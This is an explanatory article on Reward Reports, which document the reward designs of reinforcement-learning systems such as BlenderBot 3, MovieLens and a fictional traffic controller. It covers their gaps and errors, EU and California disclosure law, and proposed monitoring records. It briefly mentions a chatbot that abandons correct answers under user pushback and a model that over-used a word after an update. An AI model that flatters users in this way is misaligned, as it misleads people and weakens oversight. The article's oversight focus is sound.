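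They could also find a weakness in the feedback Meta planned to train on. Users reacted positively to 4 per cent of the largest version's messages, flagged 1.15 per cent as off topic and 1.1 per cent as nonsensical, and used the other complaints even less. More than nine messages in ten therefore got no rating. If people rate only the best and worst messages, the chatbot may have been far less helpful than the ratings suggest.

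The entries about the reward itself were much thinner:

- Reward: it is "based on minimizing safety risk". The entry mentions two mechanisms but describes only one, and it gives no weights.
- Measurement and engineering tricks: both entries are blank.
- Retraining: Meta had not said how often it would retrain the model, or how much users' ratings would count against the paid workers' labels.
- Triggers for review: Meta had specified none. The report suggests that a public scandal might prompt one.
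- Change log: there had been no changes by January 2023, and most of the entry describes a different Meta model.

The report lists three possible goals (keeping up a conversation, learning from feedback, and some sustainable mixture of the two within safety limits) without settling on one, and notes that Meta could change its priorities after release. An auditor would have learned almost nothing from it about whether Meta had rescaled a term or redefined a feature.

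### Take-up and objections

Gilbert and colleagues maintain a public collection of Reward Reports, to which others can contribute. The four examples in their paper cover BlenderBot 3, MovieLens (based on its published history), DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero and an imaginary traffic controller. None of them is a working record that a company keeps on its own system. OpenAI's explanations of its two ChatGPT incidents and X's release of its ranking weights contain some of the information found in a Reward Report, but neither follows the template.

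One obstacle is the time and staff that oversight requires. In the imaginary traffic case, officials from three agencies meet about every six weeks, and a company that changes its weights more often would need a faster process. Mehta and colleagues compare AI documentation to the environmental impact statements that US law has required for major projects since 1970. Agencies have to respond to public comments on these statements, and one project in 2020 received about 59,000 comments. There are rarely enough staff for work on that scale. The white paper suggests that universities, standards bodies and campaign groups could contribute to the reports, but the BlenderBot 3 example suggests that these groups could do little without the company's records.

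Companies also have reasons to keep their rewards secret. Published weights can help competitors and people who want to game the system, and X cited security when it withheld its weights in January 2026. A Reward Report could also be used against the company in court. To win a negligence case, a person harmed by a system generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a report that names the risk would help prove this. The white paper presents this as an advantage, and Gilbert and colleagues call the reports "design receipts" for this purpose. But if reporting is voluntary, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to write down as little as possible. Confidential filing with a regulator would keep the information from competitors and people who want to game the system, but companies would still fear lawsuits if a court could order them to hand over the file.

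Without verification, paperwork can also become a formality. Mehta and colleagues say that environmental statements came to justify projects instead of holding anyone to account. They found the same weakness in two national schemes for algorithms. Canada's questionnaire includes yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of a decision are very high, with no room to explain. China requires companies to describe their algorithms in short answers. Researchers Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du read part of the filing for the "hot search" list on the social network Weibo and concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed the filing's contents.

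Records can be wrong even when nobody is hiding anything. The MovieLens report gives the site's ranking formula as

$$0.9 \cdot \text{rank}(\text{predicted rating}) + 0.1 \cdot \text{rank}(\text{recent popularity})$$

where each rank runs from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. A film ranked 0.90 for predicted rating and 0.10 for popularity scores 0.82, while one ranked 0.82 and 1.00 scores 0.838 and appears above it. Without the popularity term, the order would be the reverse. According to the report, the designers added this term in version 4.0, but the change log for version 4.0 doesn't mention it. The traffic report has a slip of a different kind. It divides a one-hour simulation into steps of 0.2 seconds and gets 1,800 steps, but the correct number is 18,000. An auditor therefore has to compare the log with the code, and it would be safer still to generate the log automatically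 from changes to the code.

Mehta and colleagues, one of whom helped to create Reward Reports, concede that the reports can't track a system's performance over time. They propose adding regular results from a standard test such as HELM, which scores language models on seven measures, including accuracy, bias and toxicity. They would also sort users' complaints into the same categories. These changes would make reports easier to compare, but a standard test would not have measured how often a model mentioned goblins.

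Designers also cannot list every alternative reward. The white paper is inconsistent about this, since it calls such a list unrealistic but says that regulators need complete documentation, including the options designers rejected. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* proposes to keep revising the report, because nobody can specify everything in advance. A more practical duty would be to document only the alternatives that designers tried. There may be hundreds of these when a language model writes the rewards, but *RF-Agent* showed that software can store them all in a few megabytes.

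### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a Reward Report. Providers of high-risk systems must keep a technical file, and *Annex IV* lists what it must contain. They have to explain the key design choices, what the system is "designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its parameters. They must also describe planned changes and relevant changes over the system's lifetime, explain why their performance metrics are appropriate, and say how they will evaluate the system after release. Several of these items concern systems that change, whereas Gilbert and colleagues thought governance frameworks often assumed static ones.

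High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety components in road traffic management. According to Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers*, the documentation is for national authorities and the organisations that use the system, and it is a key part of the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. However, providers carry out this assessment themselves for most of the uses the Act lists.

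No provider has to produce this file yet. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms this date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers start on 2 August 2028. The amendment also simplifies documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

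General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, come under Annex XI. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces its wording, which again requires developers to state what the model is optimised for and, where applicable, how much its parameters matter. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* shows that the detail required depends on the model's size and risk. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must also describe how they adapted the model, including by fine-tuning and alignment.

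These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and developers have to give the file to the EU's AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the July amendment did not postpone them, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement. The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, for example when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, but doesn't require routine tests.

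The wording leaves developers a lot of room for interpretation. Annex XI separately requires the "number of parameters", where "parameters" means the numbers inside the network, so a developer could argue that the word doesn't cover reward weights. "Helpful, accurate and safe answers" might pass as a description of what a model is designed to optimise for, but it wouldn't reveal a reward for thumbs-up ratings or for a playful personality. A regulator who wanted the reward terms and their weights would probably have to ask for them explicitly.

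Social media feeds come under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why, but it doesn't require them to publish numerical weights. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year whether the design of their recommender systems contributes to serious risks, such as harm to public debate. They must pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year and publish a report on it, from which they can remove confidential information. Regulators can order these platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms.

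The United States has no general federal equivalent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires developers to publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses. The largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The act doesn't require developers to disclose training objectives or commission an independent audit. The white paper relies mainly on existing US law. It suggests that antitrust, liability and administrative law could each apply to some harms from reinforcement learning, and that Reward Reports could supply the evidence.

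| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Who sees the information | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex IV | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Authorities and the organisations that use the system | Usually the provider |
| AI Act, Annex XI | Applies since August 2025 | AI Office, on request | The Commission, if it chooses |
| Digital Services Act | Applies in full since February 2024 | Everyone, for the main criteria; regulators, for more detail | Independent auditors each year, for the largest platforms |
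| California's frontier AI law | Took effect in January 2026 | Everyone, but without training objectives | No required independent audit |

None of these rules requires a company to retrain a system without a particular reward term. An auditor under the Digital Services Act could confirm that a platform described its main criteria accurately without finding out whether a high weight on replies puts more angry posts in the feed.

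### What monitoring would record

The imaginary traffic report shows why keeping a log is not enough. Its controller advises automated cars near a motorway exit in Oakland, California. The reward falls by 1 for each metre per second that traffic speed differs from the target of 25, and by 0.1 for each second that a car's following gap falls short of one second. Twenty cars that each follow half a second behind the vehicle ahead therefore reduce the reward as much as traffic that is 1 metre per second too slow. The report records that the parties agreed on these numbers, but not why.

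On 1 April, officials report that the controller is holding up diesel vehicles. They start tracking diesel traffic but leave the reward alone because accidents and complaints haven't increased. On 15 May, they note a significant fall in diesel traffic at the exit and again change nothing. On 12 June, they call an emergency meeting because residents of nearby Emeryville are complaining about diesel vehicles on their streets. The log then helps them find the cause, but nobody had been counting vehicles in Emeryville or had decided how large a fall in diesel traffic should trigger a review.

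An average can hide this kind of harm. Suppose all vehicles start with the same delay, 3 per cent of them are diesel, and the controller doubles the diesel vehicles' delays while cutting those of other vehicles by 10 per cent. The average delay still falls by almost 7 per cent.

A monitoring record that could catch such problems would include:

- Outcomes that the reward leaves out, inside and outside the area that the system controls. For traffic, these include the longest journey and the number of vehicles on neighbouring streets. For a chatbot, they include how often it abandons a correct answer when a user objects.
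- Every change to a term, weight, definition or set of demonstrations, with its date, the reason for it and the effect that the designers expect. The BlenderBot 3 report recommends writing down expectations so that people can check them later. Changes to the algorithm, discount factor and training prompts belong in the same log, because they can alter what the same reward teaches.
- Both versions of any redefined measure, for long enough to see where they disagree.
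- Behaviour by user group and setting, such as vehicle type, language or chatbot personality.
- The choices that each new version makes in a fixed set of old situations.
- Results from a random group that stays on the previous version for a while. When users affect one another, as drivers do, the groups should be whole towns or roads.
- Triggers for review, each with a number, a deadline and a named person who can withdraw the update.

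Lower thresholds for review catch more problems but cause more false alarms. If a team checks 100 independent measures every week and reviews any that moves by more than three standard deviations, chance alone will cause about one false alarm a month. A rule to review any tracked word whose use more than doubles would have caught "goblin" after GPT-5.1, but only because a researcher had asked for that word to be tracked. Complaints in people's own words can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, so a sudden rise in complaints on one subject, including those from people who don't use the system, should also trigger a review.
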